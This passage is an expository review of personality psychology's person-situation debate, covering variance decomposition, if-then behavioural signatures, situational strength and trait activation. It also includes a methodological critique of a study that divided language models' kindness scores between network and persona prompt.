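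This is a good defence of trait words and of many uses of personality tests. It also means giving up the claim that traits explain much of what someone does on a particular occasion, which was a large part of what Mischel attacked. Mischel and Shoda accept that whether two people differ on average is an important question, and perhaps the best one to ask first.

### From the average back to a single occasion

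Newcomb's figures imply that a boy's average over many situations predicts his average over new situations much better than it predicts his behaviour in a single new one. Under the assumptions of the Spearman-Brown formula, an average over *k* situations correlates with behaviour in one further situation at the square root of *r* × *r_k*, where *r* is the correlation between single situations and *r_k* is the correlation between two averages over *k* situations. For the boys at the camp, that is the square root of .14 × .77, or about .33. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and someone uses a boy's average over 21 situations to guess whether he will be above or below the middle of the group. The guess will be right about 78% of the time for his average over 21 new situations, but only about 61% of the time for a single new one.

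Even a perfectly reliable average, taken over an unlimited number of situations, would correlate with a single act at no more than the square root of .14, or about .37. That is close to the .40 that Nisbett set as the upper limit of the personality coefficient. An individual's average, such as a boy's talkativeness over many situations or a network's hedging over many persona prompts, can be reliable and still predict behavior on any single occasion poorly.

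## Dividing behaviour between person, situation and their interaction

Averaging a boy's behaviour over many situations hides his own way of responding to particular ones. For example, he may be quiet at meals and loud at games, while most boys at the camp are the opposite. From the 1960s, psychologists known as interactionists argued that such patterns were too important to average away, and measured them with a method from mental test theory.

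Lee Cronbach had been working out how to divide the variation in test scores between people, questions and the pairing of the two. Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt, who worked in the same psychology department at the University of Illinois, replaced the questions with situations. According to Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, the calculations were demanding enough at the time to need the university's supercomputer.

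### The parts of a score

The method treats each observation as a sum:

behaviour = grand mean + person effect + situation effect + interaction + error

Suppose three people rate their anxiety from 0 to 10 on three occasions:

| | Speech | First date | Funeral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The grand mean, the average of all nine ratings, is 5. Anna's average is 6, so her person effect is +1. Funerals average 5, so their situation effect is zero. From these two effects we would expect Anna to score 6 at a funeral, but she scores 8. The extra 2 points are the interaction, the part of her anxiety specific to the pairing of Anna with funerals.

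To get shares of variance, we square each effect and add up the squares over the nine cells. The sums are 6 for the person, 6 for the situation and 16 for the interaction, for a total of 28. The person and the situation therefore each account for about 21% of the variance, and the interaction for about 57%.

This calculation leaves out error. Anna may have scored 8 because funerals upset her more than they upset other people, or because she had a migraine that day. We cannot tell which from a single rating. If she goes to several funerals and keeps scoring about 8, the score reflects the interaction between her and the situation. If her next scores are 5 and 6, the 8 was probably chance.

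The same reasoning applies to the whole table. If we average *n* ratings for each pairing, the interaction we calculate has an expected variance equal to the true interaction variance plus the error variance divided by *n*. We can estimate the error variance from the spread among ratings of the same pairing, then subtract its contribution, but this requires at least two ratings per pairing. With only one, we can estimate only the sum of the two variances.

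Many published estimates of the interaction's share of variance also include error. Krahé describes a 1983 study by Miller, Berg and Archer of how much people reveal about themselves to different partners. On highly intimate topics, a person's general openness accounted for 14% of the variance. The 86% reported for the particular relationship between the two partners also includes all the error, so the relationship's own share is unknown.

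### What the interactionists found

Endler and Hunt's questionnaires asked people how they would react in situations such as setting off on a long car trip, speaking to a large group or receiving a summons from the police. Over 22 samples, the interaction accounted for 17% of the variance in anxiety, the person for 8% and the situation for 7%. People differed more in which situations made them anxious than in how anxious they were overall.

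These three shares add up to only 32%. Part of the rest arose because respondents reported some reactions on the list more strongly than others, whatever the situation. *Interactionism in Psychology and Education* (Violato, 1988) puts this part at typically about 25%.

The shares of variance also explain why correlations between situations tend to be low. A situation's average effect doesn't affect a correlation, so if we ignore error, the correlation depends only on the person and interaction shares. Endler and Hunt's figures then give an average correlation between two situations of about 8/(8 + 17), or .32. Error would lower it further.

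Lakey collects results from other areas. In several of these studies the "situation" was another person, so that each participant reacted to the same set of people:

| Behaviour or judgement | Person | Situation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety felt with other members of a therapy group | 15% | 3% | 37% |
| Five broad personality traits, self-reported by students | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| How supportive people find someone | 27% | 7% | 62% |
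| How far followers see someone as a leader | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Score in a video game played in pairs | 63% | 0% | 35% |
| Players' own ratings of how well they played | 23% | 0% | 74% |

The figures for the five traits are approximate. In the leadership studies, the followers are the persons and the leaders are the situations, so the 40% means that followers largely agreed about who was leading, but people agreed very little about who is supportive. The last two rows come from the same players in the same study. A player's general skill mattered most for the objective score, while the particular teammate mattered most for the players' own ratings.

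In 1973 Kenneth Bowers reviewed eleven studies that had divided variance in this way. The interaction explained substantially more variance than either the person or the situation, and he used this to argue that trait theorists and situationists were both wrong. Two years later, Sarason, Smith and Diener calculated the shares for 102 studies. Persons and situations each explained about the same small amount, and interactions explained even less.

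The second review is much larger, but the two may not have measured the same thing. A study that describes people only by their score on one questionnaire can detect an interaction between that score and the situation, but it counts every other difference between people as error. Endler and Hunt's method counts any effect specific to one pairing of person and situation as interaction, so it will usually give a larger interaction, and sometimes one that is partly error. Krahé adds that the 102 studies varied widely in how relevant their person and situation variables were to the behaviour studied.

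Even a large, real interaction explains little by itself. Mischel warned in 1973 that without an account of how persons and situations interact, interactionism was "little more than the proclamation of a truism". Violato agrees, and adds that the studies describe behaviour after the event but do not predict it. To predict Anna's anxiety at the next funeral, we would need to know that her profile is stable, meaning that her pattern repeats.

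### People choose and change their situations

Bowers also had a second, reciprocal kind of interaction in mind. In statistical interaction, influence runs one way, from person and situation to behaviour, whereas in reciprocal interaction behaviour also changes the situation, which then affects the person again. A man who treats his colleagues with suspicion makes them guarded, which gives him new grounds for suspicion. In *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, Schneider (1982) summarises Bowers's view as being that people shape their situations as much as situations shape their behaviour. They do this partly by how they interpret events and partly by choosing where to be.

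People often choose their situations, which complicates any division of variance between person and situation. Suppose Anna and Ben both talk for ten minutes an hour at parties and two minutes an hour at home. A psychologist who observes both of them once in each place will find no person effect and will attribute all the variation to the situation. But if Anna spends eight evenings out of ten at parties and Ben spends two, she averages 8.4 minutes an hour and he averages 3.6. A psychologist who follows them through ordinary life will find a lasting difference in talkativeness, caused by how often each chooses to go to parties.

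Laboratory experiments remove the differences that arise when people choose their own situations, because the experimenter assigns people to conditions. Schneider reports that this was one of Bowers's main arguments against situationism. If people cannot choose their situations, it is not surprising that their personalities seem to matter less.

Some evidence suggests that it matters whether people choose the situations they are in. In a 1986 study that Krahé describes, Emmons and Diener asked people to list twenty typical situations from their lives. For a month, the participants recorded their emotions in those situations and whether they had chosen to be there. Extraversion correlated substantially more strongly with joy in social situations that people had chosen than in ones imposed on them.

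Most interactionists agreed that reciprocal interaction was closer to what they meant, but nearly all measured statistical interaction because they had few methods for anything else. One exception was Peterson's 1979 work with married couples. Each partner separately described the most important exchange of the day, and coders then traced how one partner's action led to the other's reaction. Such records can show how a quarrel builds up, but they don't produce a simple percentage for each spouse.

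### Why the shares are not constants

The main objection to the method is that the shares depend on how varied the persons and situations in a study happen to be, as Stephen Golding pointed out in 1975. He added that the person's share could be very low even if everyone kept the same rank in every situation.

The four children who tell one, two, three and four lies a day at home illustrate this. If each child tells one more lie a day at school, differences between the children account for 83% of the variance. If each tells ten more, those differences account for about 5%. The children keep the same order in both cases, and only the gap between home and school changes.

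Endler and Hunt knew that the situations in their questionnaire varied widely in how threatening they were, and that this inflated the situation's share of the variance. In 1975 Desmond Cartwright made the situations more alike, and the situation's share fell below the person's. He also noticed that when people took the original questionnaire twice, their total scores correlated at .95 or higher, even though only 5% of the variance had been attributed to individuals. These results are compatible because a total score adds up a person's answers over all the situations and reactions, so the differences between situations cancel out when people are compared.

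Researchers can therefore often get the answer they want. Furnham and Jaspers concluded in 1983 that some experimenters may have confirmed their own theories by using unrepresentative samples of people and questions. The textbook chapter *Consistency Within and Across Situations* reports a similar complaint from McFall and McDonel that investigators can easily design an experiment so that the person, the situation or the interaction comes out as most important.

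The rating scale can also create an interaction. Suppose a frightening situation would raise everyone's anxiety by three points, but the scale stops at 10. Someone who starts at 5 rises to 8, while someone who starts at 9 can only rise to 10. The two seem to respond differently to the situation only because the scale has an upper limit. Golding warned that such effects enlarge interactions by an amount researchers usually don't know.

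Golding proposed replacing the shares with coefficients that estimate how well people's standing in the sampled situations would carry over to other situations of the same kind. For comparisons between people, such a coefficient leaves out the situation's average effect, so it would equal 1 in both versions of the lying example. But it still rises when the people in the sample are more varied. Krahé notes that even its advocates, including Dan Olweus, doubted that it could settle the dispute between trait theorists, situationists and interactionists.

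### Five networks and five personas

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) applied a simpler division of variance to language models. The researchers combined five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) with five persona prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). Each of the 25 pairings responded to test scenarios and also judged which of two other responses better fitted a set of principles about kindness. The researchers then combined the judgements into one score per pairing, giving more weight to judges that scored well themselves.

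They credited 79% of the variance in these scores to the persona and 21% to the network, and took the 21% as a sign that networks have dispositions that persist across prompts. Their appendix gives the formula:

total variance = average variance within a network + variance between the networks' averages

The second term is the 21% attributed to the network. The first term, attributed to the persona, contains all the variation among each network's five scores. It therefore includes the interaction between network and persona and any error, as well as the average effect of each persona. If Grok alone became much kinder when prompted as a Taoist, that change would count towards the persona's share.

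If we apply the same formula to the invented anxiety ratings, treating the people as networks and the situations as personas, it gives 21% of the variance to the person and 79% to the situation, the same split that Chang and colleagues found. Yet the average effects of the situations make up only 21% of the variance, and the interaction makes up another 57%. If we started instead with the variation within each situation, the formula would give 79% to the person.

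The appendix shows the 25 scores in a chart, with no finer breakdown. Averaging each persona's scores over the five networks would give that persona's average effect. The remainder would combine interaction and error, which cannot be separated with only one score per pairing.

We would learn a lot about consistency from that step alone. If the whole 79% came from the personas' average effects, the networks would stay in the same order under every persona, and their scores under any two personas would correlate at 1. If none of the 79% came from those effects, and the scores were equally spread out under each persona, the correlations would average only about .01. The networks' 21% would then be close to chance, since filling the same table with 25 random numbers would give the networks about 17% on average. The published percentages are compatible with either extreme, but the real average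 correlation is probably well above .01, because a prompt to be empathetic should make most networks kinder.

Golding's objection applies here too. Chang and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the personas of 20 historical figures, and the judges rated Martin Luther King the kindest and Lenin and Nietzsche the least kind. Adding Lenin and Nietzsche to the five original personas would probably raise the persona's share, while using five slightly different office assistants would probably lower it. The choice of networks matters as well. All five were chat models trained to be helpful, and a network that had only been pre-trained might have differed from them much more. The 79%, like the 92.3% for personas in the ADHD study, is therefore not a constant.

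The experiment also measures only the statistical kind of interaction, because the researchers imposed every persona on every network. It cannot show whether a network would drift towards some characters and away from others over a long conversation, as its earlier replies become part of its input.

Researchers could separate interaction from error fairly easily by dividing the scenarios into two halves and calculating all 25 scores from each. A jump in Grok's kindness as a Taoist would be evidence of a real interaction if it appeared in both halves, but would probably be error if it appeared in only one. Chang and colleagues did something similar with a different set of 37 networks. They repeatedly drew two non-overlapping samples of judgements, compared the resulting scores, and found that quadrupling the number of judgements roughly halved the disagreement.

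## Stable if-then patterns as the mark of a person

An interaction that appears in two separate sets of observations is unlikely to be error. In 1994 Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright published a study applying this check to children at a residential summer camp. They wanted to know whether each child had an if-then signature and whether it lasted through the summer. A child might, for example, shout back at children who teased him but take adults' warnings quietly.

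### The summer-camp study

Earlier researchers had usually defined a situation by its place or activity, such as an arithmetic test or the dining hall. Mischel and Shoda point out that this limits what anyone can learn from the results. A boy may behave the same way in every woodworking session, but that gives us little idea of how he behaves elsewhere. His response to teasing by other children, however, may be the same in woodworking, at lunch and in the dormitory.

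To find out which situations mattered to the campers, the researchers asked children and staff to describe particular children as fully as they could. People often attached conditions to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant and whether the other person was an adult or a child. The researchers then chose five situations that occurred often and that an observer could recognise:

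- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult gave the child time out, a period of exclusion from the group's activity
- another child made a friendly approach
- an adult praised the child

The campers were 7 to 13 years old. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded responses such as verbal aggression, whining and compliance. As in the older studies, children did not keep their rank very well from one situation to another. Mischel reports that a child's aggression in one type of situation did not strongly predict their aggression in another.

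The researchers compared how often each child showed a behaviour in each of five situations with the average for all the children in that situation. These five scores make up the child's profile. The researchers calculated two profiles for each child from separate sets of occasions. The child's profile stability is the correlation between the two profiles across the five situations.

The published examples are two campers, Child 9 and Child 28. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than other children after an adult's warning, but less aggressive than average when another child approached in a friendly way. Child 28 stood out most for aggression after a friendly approach and was not particularly aggressive after a warning. Profile stability was .89 for Child 9 and .49 for Child 28.

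The researchers also calculated profile stability over the three unpleasant situations alone. These are the averages over all the children:

| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | .32 |

Only one child all summer responded to an adult's praise with physical aggression, so the researchers could not compare children's physical aggression over all five situations. The averages of .08 and .20 in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero. For aggression and compliance, the children's patterns were about as stable over the three unpleasant situations as over all five. Some children therefore reliably responded to teasing in one way and to time out in another, rather than just reacting well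 to pleasant encounters and badly to unpleasant ones.

Observers also judged how well each child fitted a type, such as "friendly", "withdrawn" or "aggressive". Their judgements were related to the shape of the child's profile as well as to average behaviour. When people call a child aggressive, they may therefore have in mind when the child is aggressive as well as how often.

### Why the researchers standardised the scores

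Nearly all children are more aggressive after teasing than after praise. If the researchers had correlated the raw frequencies, almost every child would have seemed to have a stable pattern, but the pattern would have been much the same for everyone.

Suppose that the average camper responds with verbal aggression to 40% of teasing and 20% of warnings, and that the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the children differ, is 10 percentage points in both situations. A child who responds aggressively to 50% of teasing and 10% of warnings is one standard deviation above average for teasing and one below for warnings, so the scores are +1 and −1. A child with rates of 50% and 30% scores +1 on both. This second child is more aggressive than most but has a flat profile, because the difference between the two rates is 20 percentage points, the same as for the average camper.

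The camp averages for profile stability over all five situations ranged from .19 to .47. Profile stability would be expected to average zero if behaviour depended only on a child's general level of the trait, the average effect of the situation and chance. Standardising removes the average effect of the situation. The child's general level doesn't affect the correlation between two profiles, which depends on their shape and stays the same if every score in one of them rises by a point. Only chance is left, and chance events in one set of occasions do not predict those in another.

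A less rigid trait theory can explain some of this. If a single trait of aggressiveness affects responses to warnings more than responses to praise, aggressive children will be furthest above the average after warnings, and mild children will be furthest below it. Both patterns will recur, so profile stability will be above zero. But one trait can produce only one profile shape and its mirror image. The averages in the table do not show how many different shapes the children had, so they rule out the simplest trait theory more clearly than they rule out this one.

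### How profile stability relates to other kinds of consistency

A stable profile is an interaction between person and situation that repeats, so we can estimate profile stability from two correlations that psychologists already knew about. Let *c* be cross-situational consistency and *t* temporal stability, both measured as correlations. In standardised scores, *c* is the share of the variance that comes from children's general levels. The share that comes from repeatable interactions is *t* − *c*, and the rest is error. A profile's shape does not depend on the general level, so we divide the interaction by everything except that level:

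profile stability ≈ (*t* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If scores correlate at .60 within the same kind of situation and at .20 between different kinds, profile stability should be about .40/.80, or .50. It will be above zero whenever people behave more consistently within one kind of situation than across several. Most participants in the debate already accepted that people do, so a stability above zero was to be expected. The camp study's contribution was to measure its size in observed behaviour, using situations that the children themselves distinguished.

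Allport had objected that children who each follow their own rule will look inconsistent when researchers compare them. The same variance shares show how large this effect can be. Suppose error makes up 40% of the variance. If repeatable interactions make up 20%, general levels make up the other 40% and the correlation between situations is .40. If interactions make up 40%, the correlation falls to .20, but anyone who knows people's patterns can predict their behaviour just as well. Mischel and Shoda cite 1990 work by Shoda that demonstrates this limit on the correlation. Researchers who look only for what stays the same across a child's situations or a network's persona prompts would miss such patterns.

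### People who see themselves as consistent

In 1974 Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen suggested another reason for the low correlations. Researchers had assumed that every trait applies to everybody to some degree. Bem and Allen thought a trait might be irrelevant to some people, whose behaviour would hide the consistency of everyone else. They proposed asking people how much their behaviour varied and looking for consistency only among those who said it varied little.

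Krahé describes how they tested this for friendliness and conscientiousness, using self-ratings, ratings by parents and friends, and observations of behaviour. For friendliness, the measures correlated at .57 on average among people who called themselves consistent and at .27 among those who called themselves variable. For conscientiousness, the figures were .36 and .12. Because many of the measures were ratings, these correlations partly show how well people agreed about someone rather than how similarly that person behaved in different situations.

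Some later studies confirmed the idea for particular traits, such as sociability, but others found no effect. In 1988 Miron Zuckerman and colleagues combined eight studies and concluded that the evidence was weak at best. People's views of their own consistency may also be too unstable to use for sorting them into groups. When Greaner and Penner asked people how consistent they were twice, ten weeks apart, the two sets of answers correlated at only .43.

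Mischel and Peake's college study was a stricter test because it relied on observed behaviour. It covered 63 students at Carleton College, where undergraduates had chosen which behaviours counted as conscientious. Students who saw themselves as consistent repeated their behaviour more than other students did within one type of situation, but they were no more consistent across different types.

Mischel and Shoda later reported a new analysis of the same data. Profile stability averaged near .5 for the students who saw themselves as consistent and close to zero for the others. Mischel and Shoda concluded that the first group was right about themselves, because their pattern of behavior across situations was stable.

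This result adds little evidence beyond Mischel and Peake's because, by the formula above, a group with higher temporal stability and the same cross-situational consistency must have more stable profiles. For example, if cross-situational consistency is .15 in both groups and temporal stability is .55 in one and .20 in the other, profile stability will be about .47 and .06. The new analysis is still a helpful way to describe the earlier finding.

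### The cognitive-affective system

A stable profile still needs an explanation. Mischel and Shoda's answer in 1995 was a theory of how one unchanging personality could produce different behaviour in different situations. They describe personality as a network of thoughts and feelings of five kinds:

- ways of interpreting people and events, such as taking spilled milk in the cafeteria line as an insult
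- expectations and beliefs, including beliefs about what one can do
- emotions
- goals and values
- skills and plans for acting

People differ in which of these come to mind easily and in how strongly one activates or suppresses another. Mischel and Shoda treat these connections as the structure of personality. The network describes psychological relationships and does not correspond to particular connections in the brain.

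One of their examples is someone waiting for the results of medical tests:

1. She notices certain features of the situation and interprets them as a threat to her health.
2. The interpretation makes her anxious, and the anxiety makes her look for more signs of danger, which strengthens the interpretation.
3. The threat also activates a belief that she can do nothing about it.
4. That belief increases her anxiety and leads her to expect bad news.
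5. The anxiety and the expectation together activate defensive plans, which produce her behaviour.

Much of this happens at the same time. Another patient in the same waiting room might interpret the threat the same way but have no strong link from it to feeling helpless. He might spend the time writing down questions for the doctor.

The connections stay much the same across situations, while the active thoughts and feelings keep changing. Suppose that Anna becomes irritated when she feels ignored, and Ben when people tell him personal stories. In an office where people rarely start conversations, Anna will be irritable and Ben will be content. In a chatty office, Ben will be irritable and Anna will be content. Neither of them has changed, and they may be equally irritable on average, but which of them is more irritable depends on the office.

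Mischel and Shoda apply the same reasoning to people who are unusually sensitive to rejection. Such a man may be more romantic and attentive than most when he meets a possible partner, and more controlling or even violent when an established partner pays attention to someone else. On their theory, both behaviours show what he is really like, and the task is to find out whether they serve the same goal, such as keeping a partner from leaving.

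They also built a computer simulation to check that such a system would behave as expected. It exposed 100 simulated people, each with different connections, to 15 situations. Profile stability averaged .66, and 90 of the 100 had a stability above .20. Some also showed more of the behaviour than others on average, although nothing in the program represented a general trait. A lasting difference in average behaviour therefore does not prove that people have a matching general disposition.

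The simulation cannot show that real people work this way. Mischel and Shoda acknowledge that the size of the stabilities depended on how much unpredictability they built in. The theory is also flexible enough to fit almost any pattern after the event, since a researcher can always propose connections that would have produced it. A pattern that fails to repeat is also consistent with the theory, because a person's internal state is never exactly the same on two occasions.

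Mischel and Shoda get around this by working out which thoughts and feelings matter in one area of life before making predictions about it. To study how people deal with information about their risk of breast cancer, for example, researchers would first identify the beliefs, emotions and plans that such information commonly activates. They could then predict how different people would respond. This makes the theory much easier to test, but each area requires a separate investigation.

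### Doubts about the camp study

Profile stability is an unreliable measure for any one child because it is a correlation over only five points. Two sets of five random scores will correlate at .49 or higher about one time in five, so we cannot be confident that Child 28 had a stable pattern. Chance would produce Child 9's .89 only about one time in fifty, but a study with many children will include some high values by luck. The averages over all the children are better evidence.

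Those averages are modest and uneven, partly because each profile used only some of the observations. If each used half, we can estimate with the Spearman-Brown formula that profiles based on the whole summer would correlate with those from a second, equally long set of observations at roughly .64 for verbal aggression, which is substantial, and .32 for prosocial talk, which is still low. Mischel accepts that much of the variation between situations is random, and claims only that there are stable patterns within it.

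The camp treated children with behaviour problems, particularly with aggression and self-control. These children may have had more pronounced patterns than most, and they certainly gave observers more aggression to record. Six weeks is also a short time to show that a pattern lasts.

A further difficulty is that the children did not all face the same situations. Suppose one boy's cabin mates tease him cruelly every day, while other children get only mild jokes. He may respond to teasing more aggressively than average all summer, and his profile will be stable, but his cabin mates may be the reason. Mischel and Shoda observe that children at a camp can have quite different social environments, and that one child may be bullied far more than the rest.

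Repeating the study elsewhere could have settled these doubts, but few researchers had the staff to watch people for hundreds of hours. Mischel wrote in 2004 that such direct investigations were still scarce.

### Smartphone profiles

Phones can record behaviour for weeks without observers. *Behavioral consistency in the digital age* applied the camp method to 28,692 days of phone use by 780 people. The researchers treated each of 21 apps, such as Facebook, Maps and Calculator, as a situation, and measured how often and for how long each person used it each day. They standardised the scores for each app, so that a day's profile showed which apps the person had used more or less than usual for the sample.

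They then compared profiles from the same person with profiles from different people, first for single days and then for averages over each half of a person's records:

| Measure | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened, single days | .73 | .30 |
| Time spent, single days | .81 | .49 |
| Times opened, averages | .89 | .23 |
| Time spent, averages | .91 | .39 |

The correlations between different people are well above zero even though the researchers standardised the scores. One likely reason is that people leave many of the 21 apps unopened on a given day, and an unopened app gets the same score for everyone. So the gap between the two columns is better evidence of individual patterns than the first column alone.

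The researchers also trained a program on six days of each person's profiles, then used it to identify the owner of a seventh day's profile. Using the time spent on each app, it identified the right person out of 780 in 38% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The right person was among its top ten guesses 75% of the time.

The sample is much larger and more ordinary than the camp's, and the results leave little doubt that people's patterns of phone use are distinctive, but they are weaker evidence about how people respond to situations. Campers did not usually choose to be warned, whereas phone users choose whether to open Twitter, and someone who has never installed it will get the same low score every day. The high correlations may therefore partly reflect which apps people have and habitually open. The study also did not record what people did inside an app, which would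 be closer to a child's response to teasing.

### Daily life and fixed situations

Researchers can also measure how strongly a person's behaviour depends on a feature of the situation. For instance, Anna may become much more talkative as a situation becomes more sociable, while Ben hardly changes. Kuper, Breil and colleagues (2022), in *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states*, measured many such links in the everyday lives of 952 people. The differences between people had an average reliability of .47, and their stability over a short period was .43 even after correcting for measurement error. The links were only weakly related to scores on standard trait questionnaires, so they seem to be a separate way that people differ. They are also much less stable than the weekly averages in Fleeson's studies.

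People in daily life still encounter different situations, as the campers did, but researchers can present everyone with the same ones. Horstmann, Rauthmann and colleagues did this in two of the four studies in *Distinguishing simple and residual consistencies in functionally equivalent and non-equivalent situations*. Participants first rated their own traits. On two later occasions, they read a description of a situation and reported how they would think, feel and act in it. The researchers used each person's trait score to predict both responses, subtracted the predictions from the responses, and checked whether the remainders correlated.

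It did, and the correlation was larger when the two situations were more similar. In their example, a man who dances wildly at every conference dinner, more than his general extraversion would predict, has a tendency specific to conference dinners. Some of the leftover correlation could arise because questionnaires measure traits imperfectly, but that alone would not explain why it was larger for similar situations. They also found that people who were consistent in one trait were not much more likely to be consistent in another. This suggests that there is no general type of consistent person, which fits the mixed results for Bem and Allen's proposal.

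Two people who read the same written description may picture different events. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* used live meetings instead. In the laboratory part of the study, 189 people joined six weekly online group discussions that followed a fixed procedure. Participants' momentary behaviour and feelings were associated with how they perceived the situation, although the situations were largely the same for everyone. The researchers take this as evidence that interpretation is a main link between person and situation, as the cognitive-affective theory assumes. However, participants reported their perceptions and their state at the same time, so a passing mood could have affected both answers.

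The most tightly controlled evidence comes from two online studies in *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions* (Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues, 2024), with 1,440 participants in total. Participants in one study viewed 62 pictures, and those in the other viewed 62 first-person videos. Everyone in a study saw the same material, so differences between participants could not come from encountering different situations. The interaction between person and situation still accounted for a large share of the variance in how people said they would respond.

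The researchers then tried to explain the interaction by combining people's scores on broad traits with ratings of each situation's features. For example, extraverts might respond especially strongly to sociable situations, but effects of this kind were very small at best. A psychologist who knows that Anna is an extravert and that parties are sociable can therefore predict little about her response to parties beyond what extraverts and parties are like on average. To learn her pattern, the psychologist would have to observe her at several parties and in other situations.

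## When a situation can reveal a trait

Some situations reveal more about a person's traits than others do. Suppose Nora is silent for two hours in a university library and again the next day throughout a funeral. It would be premature for someone who has seen her only in these two places to conclude that she is shy. Almost anyone would have been silent there, neither place gave her much occasion to be shy, and she may not have seen the two situations as very different.

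### Strong and weak situations

A strong situation is one whose demands are so clear that nearly everyone acts alike in it. Mischel's 1977 example was a traffic light, as Cooper and Withey (2009) recount in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*. The colour of the light predicts a driver's behaviour better than the driver's personality does. Mischel's example of a weak situation was a psychological test in which people make up a story about a picture with very little guidance.

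Sherman (2011), in *Assessing Persons, Situations and Behavior*, quotes Mischel's definition of situational strength. A situation is stronger the more it leads people to interpret events the same way, gives them the same expectations about how to respond, rewards that response, and requires only skills that everyone has. At a red light, drivers all take the signal to mean stop, know that stopping is correct, risk a fine or a crash if they drive on, and can use the brake. A yellow light is a weaker situation because drivers disagree about what to do, so cautious drivers tend to brake and bold ones tend to speed up.

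Suppose that half of all drivers are cautious and half are bold. At a red light, 99% of the cautious drivers and 97% of the bold ones stop. At a yellow light, 80% of the cautious drivers and 30% of the bold ones stop. If we see a driver stop at a yellow light, the chance that the driver is cautious rises from 50% to about 73%. If we see a driver stop at a red light, it rises only to 50.5%. But a driver who runs the red light has a 75% chance of being bold. In a strong situation, where nearly everyone behaves the same way, we learn little from people who do what everyone does, but we may learn a lot from the few who don't. For example, we learn almost nothing about a person from their silence at a funeral, but loud jokes during the service would be informative.

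A situation can be strong for one behaviour and weak for another. For example, nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but only some drum their fingers on the wheel while they wait. A situation can also have a large average effect without being strong in this sense, as in the earlier example where every child told ten more lies a day at school than at home.

### Whether traits predict better in weak situations

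If everyone behaves identically, a trait cannot correlate with the behaviour, because there are no differences to predict. Psychologists usually make the broader claim that traits predict behaviour less well in stronger situations. That claim needs evidence, and Cooper and Withey found less research support for it than its wide acceptance would suggest.

Some of the better evidence comes from the workplace. In 2009 Rustin Meyer, Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio combined earlier studies and found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in occupations where situations were typically weak. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018) write that many studies support the general idea, but that its intuitive appeal may have discouraged researchers from studying situational strength in its own right. However, Ulrike Maaß and Matthias Ziegler reported in 2017 that situational strength did not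 change how well narcissism predicted self-promotion.

Sherman tested the claim in everyday life. About 200 students described their personalities. At each of four later visits, they described a situation from the previous day and how they had behaved in it. The descriptions of personality and behaviour had 42 matching items, such as being a talkative person and being talkative in that situation. Sherman correlated the two sets of items for each student in each situation, and the average correlation was about .39. Two raters also described an ideal strong situation, full of demands and pressure to conform. The more a student's situation resembled their description, the less the student's behaviour matched their personality, with a standardised coefficient of −.26.

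That is a moderate effect in the expected direction, but situational strength may not be the cause. The students' strong situations also tended to offer little chance of closeness to other people (the two measures correlated at −.65), which could explain the effect instead. In addition, one student's personality correlated at nearly .30 with a different student's behaviour, because some traits and behaviours are common to most people. The test scores included this shared part, so an examination may have lowered the match simply because almost everyone is less talkative in an examination than people generally say they are.

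Social norms can make people look consistent, but they don't account for all of it. In a study of several countries, Locke (2017) removed the consistency that came from norms and found that people in every country, including Japan, still showed consistency distinctive of them as individuals.

The evidence gives good reason to ignore behaviour that nearly everyone shares, but it doesn't show how much a moderately strong situation weakens a trait's influence. The same caution may apply to a persona prompt that spells out how a character should speak (see the next section).

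### An occasion for the trait

A fair test needs more than a weak situation. On Sunday evening Nora is home alone, free to do whatever she likes, and again she doesn't say a word. Her silence isn't evidence of shyness either, because nobody is there for her to be shy around. A trait affects behaviour only when something in the situation is relevant to it, a principle psychologists call trait activation.

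Strength and relevance can occur in any combination:

| Setting | Free to talk or stay silent? | Occasion for shyness? |
|---|---|---|
| Library reading room | No | Hardly any |
| Queue to offer condolences after a funeral | No | Yes |
| Evening alone at home | Yes | No |
| Lunch with new colleagues | Yes | Yes |

In the queue after the funeral, Nora has to speak to strangers, which a shy person may dread, but custom calls for a few words and nearly everyone says them. Only the lunch gives her both a reason to be shy and enough freedom for shyness to affect how much she says.

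A situation must also be relevant to a trait for behavior in it to count as evidence against that trait. Even if Nora looks perfectly relaxed in the library, we can't conclude that she isn't shy.

Robert Tett and Hal Guterman tested trait activation in 2000. They used questionnaires to measure five traits, including sociability, empathy and risk-taking. Participants then read ten short scenarios for each trait and said what they would do. Judges rated how relevant each scenario was to its trait. People's trait scores predicted their intentions better in the more relevant scenarios, and their intentions were more consistent across scenarios relevant to the same trait. The study's main weakness is that it measured intentions, not behavior, and someone who says they would introduce themselves to a stranger may not do it.

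The result about consistency bears on Mischel's critique because a study that mixes relevant and irrelevant situations will underestimate how consistent people are. Suppose a researcher observes people in ten situations, five of which are relevant to shyness. Behaviour correlates at .40 between any two of those five and at zero in every other pair. Only 10 of the 45 pairs consist of two relevant situations, so the average correlation is about .09. The researcher might conclude that shyness barely exists, although people are moderately consistent in the situations relevant to it.

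This defence of traits is easy to abuse. A researcher who finds a low correlation can always say afterwards that the situation was not relevant, and then no result could count against the trait. Tett and Guterman avoided this by having judges rate relevance separately from the participants' answers.

Later research reasonably supports the principle. Between 2011 and 2019, 60 studies reported 262 tests of predictions from trait activation theory, and about 60% of the results were statistically significant. That is far more than chance would produce. However, journals' preference for positive results probably raises the figure, and a significant effect can still be small.

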